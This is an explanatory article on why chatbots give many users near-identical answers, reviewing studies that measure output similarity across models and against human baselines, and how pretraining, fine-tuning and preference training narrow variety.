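# When many users get the same AI output: what is lost and who is responsible

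## What it means for many users to get the same output

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini write a new answer to each request, but people who ask for similar things often get similar answers, such as the same slogan, the same list of causes for a war or the same assessment of a rash. Researchers use several names for this, including mode collapse, homogenisation and algorithmic monoculture, and they do not always mean the same thing by them. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, attributes this confusion to a failure to state what the answers are for. The purpose matters because variety is good in a set of short stories but bad in a set of drug doses.

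This kind of sameness is a property of a set of answers. A user can read a reply closely and find nothing wrong with it, but still have no way of telling whether anyone else got the same one.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The system draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the answer. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) represents the possible answers as a tree. The request is the root, each possible token opens a branch, and each complete answer is a path from the root to a leaf. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. Two people who send the same request to the same model start from the same root, and how likely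 they are to reach the same leaf depends on how unevenly the probability is divided among the branches.

A setting called temperature changes how lopsided the probabilities are. It raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. For example, a model might give three candidate first words probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. At a temperature of 1 these stay the same, and two users have a 46 per cent chance of drawing the same word (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). At 0.5 the probabilities become roughly 78, 20 and 2 per cent, and the chance of a match rises to 65 per cent. At 2 they flatten to about 47, 33 and 19 per cent, and the chance falls to 37 per cent. At 0 the system always takes the most likely word.

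Over a long answer, the small chances of diverging at each token add up. If two users' texts have matched so far and have a 95 per cent chance of matching on each next token, the chance that they still match after 100 tokens is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. So two users will seldom get the same long essay word for word, but they can easily get the same five-word motto. Two essays with different wording can still have the same content.

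*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which the company's engineers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one of Alibaba's Qwen models 1,000 times. They set the temperature to 0, which in theory should have produced 1,000 identical texts. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". This first difference changed the wording but not the fact. The responses differed because the server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds rounded numbers. That can change the result slightly, which is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When the engineers made the arithmetic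 independent of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Users rarely control how varied a model's answers are. Three parties shape an answer: the developer who trains the model, the deployer who builds it into a product, and the user who asks. On some models the deployer can choose the temperature. But according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but its default, so for that model the developer alone decides how varied the sampling is. Users may not lose much by this, because a higher temperature adds more incoherence than novelty, as Rios-Sialer notes from earlier work.

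### What can be the same, and where

The simplest way for outputs to be the same is to have identical wording. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put open-ended requests to more than 70 models. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help, two Qwen models returned exactly the same line: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." This is less striking than a match between rival companies' models would be, but those also share stretches of text. OpenAI's GPT-4o and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

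Answers can also share an idea and differ in wording, as when one user reads that time is a river and another that the hours flow past like a stream. This kind of sameness is harder to pin down, because someone has to decide how broadly to define an idea. "Time is a river" and "time is a thief" are two ideas if the idea is the image, but arguably one if the idea is that time carries things off. Any two answers to the same request will also share a subject, and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the similarity Jiang and colleagues measured is to be expected for that reason. People also don't fully agree on what counts as a different answer. In a small study, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, asked people whether a user would find pairs of responses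 meaningfully different. The judges agreed with one another 99 per cent of the time on questions with one correct answer, and 74 per cent of the time on creative writing.

Some answers share only a conclusion. Jain and colleagues use the example of asking how many divisors 196 has. One answer might factorise the number as 2² × 7² and multiply 3 by 3. Another might list the pairs (1 and 196, 2 and 98, 4 and 49, 7 and 28, 14 with itself). The reasoning differs, but both give nine.

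Word-for-word copies generally share the same main idea and conclusion, but texts with merely similar wording may not. For example, "you can take these two medicines together" and "you cannot take these two medicines together" share nearly every word but reach opposite conclusions. The term *near-identical output* covers answers that share their wording or their main idea without matching in every word, so a claim about near-identical output means little unless the writer specifies which.

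It also matters whether the sameness occurs within one model or across several. *Within-model repetition* is one model giving similar answers when many people, or one person many times, ask it the same thing. *Cross-model convergence* is different models, often from different companies, giving similar answers to the same request. One can occur without the other. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name things in one word, eight times each. Claude Fable 5, asked for a cheese, chose gouda all eight times, which was not the usual answer among the other models. Its users would all get the same cheese, but anyone who tried a second company's model would probably get a different one. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95 per cent of the time, so a second model would usually give the same answer.

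The third place is outside the models, in people's work. *Homogenisation* here means that the work of many people becomes more alike than it would have been without AI. Showing this requires a comparison with what they would have done unaided, since many people asked for a tree would also think of an oak. If a thousand people receive the same motto and none of them uses it, their work has not become more alike, even though the model repeated itself.

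### Broadcasts and right answers

Single sources reached mass audiences long before AI. Until the 1980s, according to *AI-generated podcasts* (2025), many countries had a public broadcaster with either a monopoly or a far greater reach than its rivals, and this helped to sustain the idea of one public sphere, a common space in which a nation debates. The paper adds that this single sphere was always more vision than reality, since working people had long debated in pubs and through flyers and posters. Still, people who listened to an evening bulletin knew that their neighbours had heard the same words, and that the neighbours knew this too. They could argue about it the next morning, and the station could correct any mistake in front of much the same audience.

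A chatbot replies to each user privately, in answer to the user's own phrasing, and nothing on the screen shows that many other people have received the same reply. Suppose two colleagues each ask a chatbot about a supplier and bring the same assessment to a meeting. They appear to have reached it separately, whereas everyone there would have counted one source if both had been quoting the evening news.

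When many users privately get the same AI output, they have something in common but don't know it, so they can't use it as common ground. They get the uniformity of mass media together with the isolation of a personal feed. Much of the worry about personalised media is instead about outputs that differ. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) warns that customised content will isolate each user from any shared public narrative, and *Filter Babel* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which media experience is wholly private and people lose the common ground they need to understand one another. Whether a user gets the same reply as others or a different one varies with the request. Someone who supplies three pages of company history with a request for a motto is less likely to get the stock answer.

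There is no sharp line between a broadcast and a private reply. Someone who buys a greeting card reads a warm, personal message and knows that the shop has a rack of them. Search results appear on a private screen, yet each leads to a page that anyone else can visit and dispute. A chatbot user who has read that models tend to repeat certain mottos is partly in the card buyer's position. What seems to matter in these cases is whether people know that many others receive the same thing and whether there is a common object they can all point to.

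*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, recommends imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message. In its example, they ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most are curious or careful and a few may mean harm, so the model should look for the best single way to respond to all of them. Anthropic concludes that the model's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". It also warns that errors can repeat across conversations and become harder to correct.

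Repetition is welcome when a question has one correct answer. Every user who asks for 17 times 24 should get 408, and varying the answer would only introduce errors. Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight types according to what would count as a worthwhile difference between two answers, and for questions with one correct answer, no difference counts. Their example is "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" Even that question is ambiguous, because Mexico is the largest by population and Argentina by area. A model that always answers Mexico chooses one reading for every user without telling them. By contrast, "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many correct answers, so a model that always answers Spain is correct but gives every user the same answer.

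Even if every answer is correct, the repetition may still do harm. It also does not establish that the answer is correct. If a thousand people multiply 17 by 24 on paper and nearly all get 408, their agreement is good evidence, because mistakes would have produced many different answers. A thousand people reading one model's answer is much closer to a thousand people reading the result of a single calculation.

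### Three requests, a thousand times each

Imagine three groups, each made up of a thousand strangers. In the first, each person runs a small company and asks a chatbot for a motto. In the second, each asks whether it is safe to combine the same two medicines. In the third, each asks what caused the First World War.

A motto is meant to set one company apart. If three hundred of the thousand owners receive the same line, it loses value only because others have it. Each owner might have been delighted with it as the only recipient. Changing the words may not help, because three hundred differently worded mottos that all promise to "empower" or "unlock" something are just as poor at distinguishing one firm from another.

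With the medicines, almost everything is reversed. The thousand people need the same correct conclusion, and it makes no difference to them whether the wording varies. A wrong answer harms the person who acts on it however many others received it. Sameness changes the pattern of harm, because mistakes that would have been scattered now reach everyone who asked. It also makes checking with a second chatbot less useful, since the second model may tend to make the same mistake. Answers can be too uniform even when the general answer is right, because a patient with failing kidneys may need a different answer from a healthy one. Dhingra considers a related request, about managing severe chronic pain, and concludes that good responses should agree on verified facts and safe doses while still laying out a range of treatments.

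The First World War falls between the two. Some facts about it should be the same in every answer, such as who declared war on whom and when. But historians still dispute how much weight to give to the alliances, to decisions in Berlin and Vienna, or to the mobilisation timetables. A thousand readers could each get a reasonable account that stresses the same causes and omits the same one. None of them would be misinformed, but as a group they may hold a narrower range of explanations. Forcing the answers to vary is risky because, as Jain and colleagues point out, a model pushed towards difference for its own sake could misrepresent historical events. Much also depends on what the repeated answer contains. If everyone reads the same even-handed survey of the rival explanations, they have more to disagree about than if everyone reads the same confident verdict, though they all still start from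 the same list of explanations.

How similar are the answers people actually get, and why do models converge? Does the similarity carry over into people's own work, do the same errors affect many people at once, and does the range of what people know narrow? When a thousand people have received the same output, can any of them call it original, and who is morally and legally responsible for it?

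## How alike the outputs are

To show that chatbots' answers are unusually alike, a researcher needs a way to score similarity and a baseline to compare the score with. The natural baseline is what people write in reply to the same requests. Most studies lack one, which causes much of the disagreement about the evidence.

### Scoring similarity

Most studies use embeddings, because counting shared words would miss the similarity between two answers that put the same idea differently. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Developers train the model so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Researchers then compute the cosine similarity of two vectors by multiplying the lists number by number, adding up the results and dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths. Two copies of the same text score 1. With only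 two numbers per text, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0.

A similarity score of 0.8 does not mean that two texts share 80 per cent of their content, and the scale varies between embedding models. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores of 0.657 and 0.727 for the same human answers under two different embedding models. Scores from different studies therefore can't be compared directly.

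Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each from every model they tested. They examined 25 of the models in detail. For each model and request, they averaged the similarity among the 50 answers, and the average was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models.

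They also pooled the 1,250 answers that the 25 models gave to each request and picked out the 50 most similar to one another. On average, those 50 came from about eight models. They would all have come from one model if every model had its own distinct way of answering. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that they would have come from about 22 if it made no difference which model had written an answer. So the models overlap a good deal but are far from interchangeable.

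The identical motto from two Qwen models is harder to interpret. Schaeffer's team note that identical answers are common whenever a request has a few obvious replies. People asked to complete "as busy as a" often give the same word too.

### A stricter baseline

Jiang and colleagues compare their similarity scores with those for pairs of answers to different requests, which typically score between 0.1 and 0.2. One of these pairs consists of a blurb for an invented religion and an account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Schaeffer and colleagues object that almost any sensible writers answering the same request would score above that baseline. Two people's accounts of the oxygen scenario would score much higher simply because they share a topic and a language.

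The stricter test measures the similarity between two answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer's team ran this test on answers from 43 of the original models, and separated the ideas in two ways. For 50 requests, a clustering program grouped answers with similar embeddings, and the researchers compared answers from different groups. Claude Fable 5 also read 100 answers to each of 15 requests and sorted them by main idea. The median similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.72 with clustering and 0.70 with the model's labels. Similarity was above 0.8 for 32 per cent of these pairs with clustering and 20 per cent with the model's labels, so a score above 0.8 doesn't show that two answers share an idea.

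Only part of the similarity comes from answering the same request. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61 per cent of pairs had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 times the rate for pairs with different ideas under clustering, and 3.1 times the rate under labelling.

These rates also give a rough estimate of how often answers share an idea. If 32 per cent of different-idea pairs pass the threshold and every same-idea pair does, at least 43 per cent of all pairs must share an idea for the total to reach 61 per cent. With the 20 per cent rate, the minimum is just over half. The estimate is crude because the 61 per cent describes pairs from a single model, whose consistent style may raise the score, while the different-idea pairs come from a pool of many models' answers.

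The stricter baseline may also be too strict. It contains only model answers, so any traits that all models share will raise it and hide some of the sameness it is meant to reveal. Schaeffer and colleagues found that style adds almost nothing to the similarity score when the subjects differ, with unrelated answers scoring 0.111 within a model and 0.109 across models. Style might matter more when the subject is the same, but they could not test this without human answers.

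### One favourite and a long tail

The main example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted embeddings of the 25 models' answers on a two-dimensional map and described two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". But such a map leaves out much of the variation between answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues made similar maps for newer models, the two dimensions captured only 25 to 41 per cent of it.

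They then counted the metaphors directly instead of using embeddings. They collected 750 answers containing time metaphors from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had Claude Fable 5 record what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them. Sculptors, pickpockets and weavers each appeared in between 13 and 19 per cent. Fires, currencies, trains, glaciers and about thirty other images appeared less often. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because 132 answers gave more than one metaphor. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, the river's share was 85 per cent. In 2,150 answers from the original study's models, counted the same way, the river's share was 90 per cent and weaving's was 3 per cent.

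By these counts, the second cluster is very small, but the models do use the river very often. Of the twelve topics that Schaeffer's team tried, which included love, silence and the internet, time also produced the least varied answers within a single model. Across all twelve, the most common idea made up an average of 48 per cent of the answers that the labelling model could classify.

Jiang and colleagues revised their paper in October 2026, a month after this criticism appeared. The first version described the time metaphors as forming "just two primary clusters". The revision describes "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", a claim about the map rather than the ideas. It also calls the figure for unrelated answers "not a matched baseline". The first version called for solutions in how developers train models, while the revision presents training as only one part of the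 remedy. The 79 per cent figure and the range for different models have not changed.

A simplified case shows how much a long tail of rare answers matters to users. Suppose one answer has an 80 per cent share and ten others have 2 per cent each. Two random users match if both get the common answer or both get the same rare one, so the probability of a match is 0.8² + 10 × 0.02² = 0.644.

Another measure is the *effective number of answers*, the number of equally common answers that would give the same variety. It is the exponential of the entropy, which is the sum of −p ln p over every answer's share p. With one answer at 80 per cent and ten at 2 per cent each, the entropy is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 10 × 0.02 ln 0.02 = 0.179 + 0.782 = 0.961, and e^0.961 is about 2.6. These eleven answers therefore offer about as much variety as two or three equally common ones. The table keeps the most common answer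 at 80 per cent and divides the rest in different ways.

| How the other 20 per cent divides | Probability that two users match | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| One answer with 20 per cent | 0.680 | 1.6 |
| Ten answers with 2 per cent each | 0.644 | 2.6 |
| A hundred answers with 0.2 per cent each | 0.640 | 4.1 |

Lengthening the tail from one answer to a hundred makes the effective number of answers two and a half times as large, but it barely changes the chance that two users match. The tail matters to someone who asks for a hundred metaphors and picks through them, but it makes little difference to a thousand people who each take the first one they get, because about 800 of them will get the most common one. Even a metaphor with a 2 per cent share will go to about 20 of them.

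Schaeffer and colleagues are right that models produce far more than two ideas, so a better request may be enough to get the others. But these less common ideas do not weaken the concern that most users receive the same thing. By their own measure, the effective number of images in the 750 time metaphors was 6.2, and it fell to 1.9 among the answers that gave only one.

A pooled share also doesn't show where the variety comes from. If the share is 80 per cent, every model might give the favourite 80 per cent of the time, and switching to another company's chatbot would then add no more variety than asking the same one again. Alternatively, 80 per cent of models might always give the favourite, while each of the others always gives some answer of its own. Two users of the same model would then always get the same answer, and only switching could add variety. Real models fall somewhere between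 these cases. Davey and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models, so switching adds more variety than asking again.

### Answers one word long

Parikh avoided the problems of embeddings by asking for one-word answers, which either match or don't. *The One-Word Census* contains 96 such requests. The Sahara made up 99 per cent of the deserts named, oak 95 per cent of the trees, hammer 95 per cent of the tools and rose 92 per cent of the flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 per cent of the total. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58 per cent. Some categories had no strong favourite. The most common virtue, for example, was honesty, with 23 per cent.

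One request was just "Pick a word," with no category. The models answered "serendipity" in 372 of 816 cases, or 46 per cent. The next most common answer was "apple," with 44 cases. The models gave 122 different words in all, but two answers drawn at random would match more than a fifth of the time.

The one-word instruction does not seem to cause these favourites. When Parikh left it out and counted the first tree that each reply settled on, oak still made up 95 per cent of the answers. Names were an exception, though. Picasso was the most common painter in one-word answers, but Vincent van Gogh was the most common when models could write more. Models do not simply pick common words either. "Potato" is a more common English word than "carrot", yet it made up 4 of 828 vegetables, while carrot made up 92 per cent. If models chose among these answers in proportion to how common the words are,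 the favourite would make up an average of 12 per cent of the answers in a category, rather than the 63 per cent it does.

The 87 models from the larger labs agreed slightly more than the whole panel did, so small or obscure models don't account for the result either. But the census counts every model equally, however many users it has, so its percentages are shares of model answers, not of the answers the public receives.

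To compare individual models, the census gives each one a *surprisal* score, which measures how unlikely its answers are given what all the other models answered. For each answer, the formula is

surprisal = −log₂ ((c + 1) / (N + V))

where c is how many times the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of answers they gave in the category, and V is the number of different answers. Adding one to c keeps an answer that no other model gave from scoring infinity. The result is in bits, and each extra bit means that the answer is half as likely.

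Suppose the other models gave 832 answers for a tree, covering ten kinds, and 790 of the answers were oak. Oak scores −log₂ (791/842), or 0.09 bits. A tree that came up 12 times scores 6.0 bits, and one that no other model named scores 9.7. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers.

The scores ran from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. Phi-4 is an outlier. A third of its answers came from no other model, but not all of these were useful, and one gave "barometer" as a type of weather. Without Phi-4, the highest score is 3.68, which still means about a sixfold difference in how likely the other models would be to give a model's answers. Of the 105 models, 27 never gave a unique answer.

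A model can score high because it keeps giving the same unconventional answers or because its answers vary from one request to the next. Claude Fable 5 mostly repeats the same answers, such as gouda. WizardLM-2 scored 3.04 in the main test, where its answers varied, but only 0.94 when Parikh set the temperature to 0, so its most likely answers are about as conventional as those of any model in the panel.

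When models avoid the favourite answer, they tend to choose the same alternative. Mustard made up 91 per cent of the condiments other than ketchup, and Tesla made up 95 per cent of the inventors other than Edison. Answers also cluster when the prompt asks for something unusual, with durians making up 44 per cent of the "unusual" fruits.

### Whether models are becoming more alike

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. The models answered the 100 requests that Jiang and colleagues had used and took the Alternate Uses Task, a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses for everyday objects such as a shoe or a hammer. The researchers compared models from different providers released at around the same time, and measured the distance between their answers as 1 minus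 the cosine similarity.

On the uses test, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the real requests, it fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times, using different models to represent each provider, and the distance declined every time.

The direction looks solid, but the second decline is very small, and the first may partly reflect the length and layout of the answers. Patel and colleagues embedded each model's whole list of uses as one text, so the distance could shrink without the ideas converging if newer models write longer lists or lay them out more similarly. They list answer length and structure among the things still to check. They also drew only one answer per model for each request, so their data can't show whether individual models have become more repetitive. On that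 question, Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 within their newer models, close to what Jiang and colleagues had reported for older ones.

The census found that not every model line converges as it improves. Across six major providers, surprisal tended to fall with successive releases (a correlation of −0.27). But a company's releases mix large models with small, fast ones, and when Parikh compared only models of the same tier, the correlation weakened to −0.12, which could easily be chance. The GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen lines did become more conformist. Claude models did too until Opus 4.5, which had the lowest score in the panel, but some later ones reversed the trend. Opus 5 scored 1.67 and Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98, although Opus 5.5 fell back to 1.35.

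### Compared with people

For 20 of the categories in the census, psychologists had already recorded the first example each person gave. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of them. On average, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of model answers and 36 per cent of human ones. Oak was the first tree named by 31 per cent of people. The models also rarely gave some answers that are common among people. An orange was the first fruit named by 14 per cent of people, but it appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers. For countries, people's answers were more concentrated than the models'. Two thirds of the people, who were American students, named the United States, while the models' answers were spread over Japan, France, Canada and others.

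Because eight answers from one model aren't equivalent to answers from eight people, Parikh also gave each model a single vote, for its most frequent answer. In the 14 categories with full human data, the top answer then took 75 per cent of the models' votes and 34 per cent of the people's. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The comparison is still loose, because the people were US undergraduates in about 2004 and were listing as many examples as they could. A broader group would probably have varied more, which would widen the gap. The 20 categories also lean towards those with an obvious favourite.

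In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Wenger and Kenett gave the same creativity tests to 102 people recruited online and 22 models. The main comparison used only seven of the models, each from a different company, so that closely related models would not inflate the similarity. Participants, both people and models, listed uses for objects, wrote chains of words in which each word was suggested by the last, and listed ten words as unrelated as possible. The table gives the average distance between two participants' answers, and higher numbers mean more variety.

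| Task | Between models | Between people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Uses for an object, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models were about as original as people, scoring slightly higher on two of the tests and slightly lower on the other, so a user who saw only one list would have had no reason to suspect that other users' lists were similar. Some of the human participants might have used chatbots, so Wenger and Kenett also checked answers that earlier researchers had collected in person, before the rise of language models around 2022. Those answers were about as varied as the participants' answers.

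Models may phrase their answers alike as well as give the same uses. The one-word row keeps only one-word uses, which removes most differences of phrasing and cuts the gap from 0.279 to 0.142. Wenger and Kenett stress that a gap remains, but the drop of roughly half suggests that the larger figure partly reflects similar phrasing.

The study was published in *PNAS Nexus* in March 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*. Dolan (2026) notes in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* that it covered only verbal tasks, and that drawing or composing music might give different results.

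These short tests differ from the emails, explanations and plans that people usually ask chatbots for. Davey and colleagues come closest to providing a human baseline for such requests. They chose 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, each with about three replies written by volunteers, from a collection of conversations. They then drew 50 replies to every prompt from each of 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Replies from different people had an average similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.750 for replies from different models and 0.857 for repeated replies from the same model.

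The last of these figures has no human counterpart, since nobody can ask a person the same thing 50 times and get fresh answers, but it describes what happens when many people rely on one chatbot instead of on one another. It is fairer to compare how alike different models' answers are with how alike different people's answers are, and that gap is 0.093. Models' answers were more alike than people's in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, one of the languages these models handle worst. More generally, Davey and colleagues found that the better a model translated into a language, the more alike its answers in that language were, relative to people's.

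The models' replies were about four times as long as the volunteers', which complicates these comparisons. To check the effect of length, the researchers cut every reply to 500 characters and compared the four-character sequences in each, without using embeddings. Replies from the same model shared 27 per cent of their sequences on average, and replies from different people shared 13 per cent. Both figures were almost the same before the cut, so length does not explain why one model repeats itself more than people repeat one another. The researchers did not run this check on replies from different models. The comparison between models relies on one embedding model and on replies of very different lengths, and it includes none of the closed models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

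It is well established that models have strong favourites and that models from rival companies often share them. One-word answers show this without embeddings, and models agree on them far more often than people do. Models' longer answers also seem to be more alike than people's, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much. Getting one would require many people and many models to answer the same requests at similar length, with some assurance that the people had written their own answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on a small scale, with three requests and paid online workers, but left out the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

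## Why models converge and what makes their answers differ

Developers build a chatbot in stages, any of which could narrow its answers. In pretraining, they train a network to predict the next token in a huge body of text, producing a *base model* that continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, followed by training that rewards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. A few developers publish a copy of the model after each stage, so researchers can see at which stage the answers become less varied. These copies come from smaller open models, so conclusions about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini depend on assuming that they behave similarly.

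### Overlapping training text

Rival developers pretrain on much of the same public text, so their models could pick up the same associations, in which case base models should already lean towards the answers that finished assistants give. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) tested this by having three base models complete metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. After a plain opening ("Here is a metaphor about time: time is"), the completions varied widely, with time compared to a rubber band and a worm, among other things. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as an assistant might, 87 per cent of the completions from Meta's Llama compared time to a river. A thief was the comparison in 85 per cent of completions from OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and 76 per cent from Alibaba's Qwen. All three models most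 often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, but the most common comparison for nostalgia differed for each model.

A few words in the style of an assistant were therefore enough to make models strongly favour certain answers without any post-training. Human writing may not be the only source of this effect, because recent pretraining text can include chatbot-style answers. Fortier and colleagues suggest this is one reason Qwen needed the least prompting to converge.

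Parikh found a similar leaning without sampling any answers. For each category in the one-word census, he compared the probabilities that base models gave to the panel's six or so most common answers. The base models gave the highest of these probabilities to the panel's most common answer in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, against 17 per cent by chance.

More common words tend to get more answers within a category, but frequency alone doesn't determine the favourite, as the census's carrots and potatoes showed. The favourite was the most common of the words given in only 14 of the 96 categories, and "serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 answers to "Pick a word." How often writers use a word as the standard example of its category, such as oak for trees, may matter more. Neither study searched the pretraining text for such associations.

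### Example answers

If example answers cause convergence, convergence should rise sharply after supervised fine-tuning. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the largest model that Parikh followed through every stage, 23 per cent of the base model's answers matched the panel's favourites. The share rose to 54 per cent after fine-tuning and was 57 per cent after all the reward-based training. Fine-tuning also produced the largest increase in the two smaller models he followed.

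Part of that jump comes from the model learning to answer at all. OLMo ranked the panel's favourite first in 68 per cent of categories both before and after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning raised the favourite's share of the probability among the leading candidates from 44 to 58 per cent.

Fortier and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about unrelated topics. This was enough to reveal a favourite image for four of the five topics. They then added a single metaphor for each topic. When it used the image that was already most common, that image appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of answers. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1 to 12 per cent. An example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and 48 per cent of answers still compared time to a river.

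They conclude that fine-tuning amplifies favourites but cannot introduce them. But in their own results, five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor taught it to the model, and commercial fine-tuning uses far more data. Current models also keep writing stories about a lighthouse keeper called Elias. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reports that the name is uncommon in literature and web text. Of the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data, only about 3,053, or 3.8 per cent, contained any of 11 unusual words typical of these lighthouse tales. A small set of examples may therefore have an outsized influence, although it is unclear why these ones did.

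### Rewards for typical answers

In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If the judges prefer conventional answers, the trained model will produce more of them. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people do tend to prefer conventional answers, meaning those with a high probability under a base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more ratings would not remove that bias.

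Developers often automate the judging with a reward model, which is trained to predict people's ratings. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each answer and found that reward models' scores matched those ratings less well when the answers were of similar quality. A reward model can therefore score one of two equally good answers higher, and training will push the language model towards that answer.

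To limit such effects, developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the model as it was before this training. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show why this may not preserve variety. The best trade-off between reward and penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

p × exp(R / β)

where p is the answer's original probability, R is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model originally compares time to a river 40 per cent of the time, and to a thief or a train 30 per cent each. The river gets a reward of 1.0 and the others get 0.9.

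| Penalty strength β | Factor by which the river's odds grow | River's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 42% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 64% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 99.99% |

When the penalty is weak, a small difference in reward becomes a very large difference in probability. Dropping the penalty would not help. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the pressure to converge comes from maximising the average reward, and that the penalty only restrains it.

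Rewarding all correct answers equally doesn't restore variety either, because it leaves their relative odds unchanged. Suppose a model solves a problem by one correct method 45 per cent of the time and by another 5 per cent of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. Equal rewards push the two methods towards 90 and 10 per cent, so the first remains nine times as likely as the second.

The formula describes the result training moves toward, but real training may stop well short of it. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) examined versions of OLMo 3 that went straight from the base model to reward-based training. These versions kept 93 per cent of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

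### Why studies blame different stages

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, attributes the similarity of a model's answers to preference training rather than fine-tuning. Liu asked models each factual question ten times and measured the share of questions for which all ten answers fell into a single group. For Zephyr, an open model built on one from Mistral, the share was 0 per cent at the base stage, 1.5 per cent after fine-tuning and 4.0 per cent after preference training. For Tülu 3, another model line, the final figure was only 0.5 per cent.

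By contrast, Fortier and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, answers to most open-ended requests already had an average similarity above 0.7. Later training stages raised it only modestly.

These measures can give conflicting results even for the same model. For example, a model might start with five equally common answers. Fine-tuning might then raise one of them to 80 per cent, and preference training to 95 per cent, with the other four always sharing the rest equally.

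| Stage | Chance that two answers match | Chance that all ten match |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | almost 0% |
| After fine-tuning | 65% | 11% |
| After preference training | 90% | 60% |

Comparing pairs makes fine-tuning look like the main cause of convergence, while requiring all ten to match makes preference training look like the main cause. The tasks also differ, since Liu's factual questions leave less room for variety than a request for a metaphor.

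The training data also affects at which stage of training models lose variety. Karouzos and colleagues compared two lines of OLMo 3. One was trained on reasoning written by two other models, and lost 62 per cent of the base model's variety in fine-tuning and 4 per cent in preference training. The other used more varied sources and lost 38 per cent and 23 per cent at the same stages. They ended up with similar amounts of variety, 38 and 34 per cent of the original. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the second line started from the first one's fine-tuned model. Still, preference training can only remove variety that fine-tuning has left.

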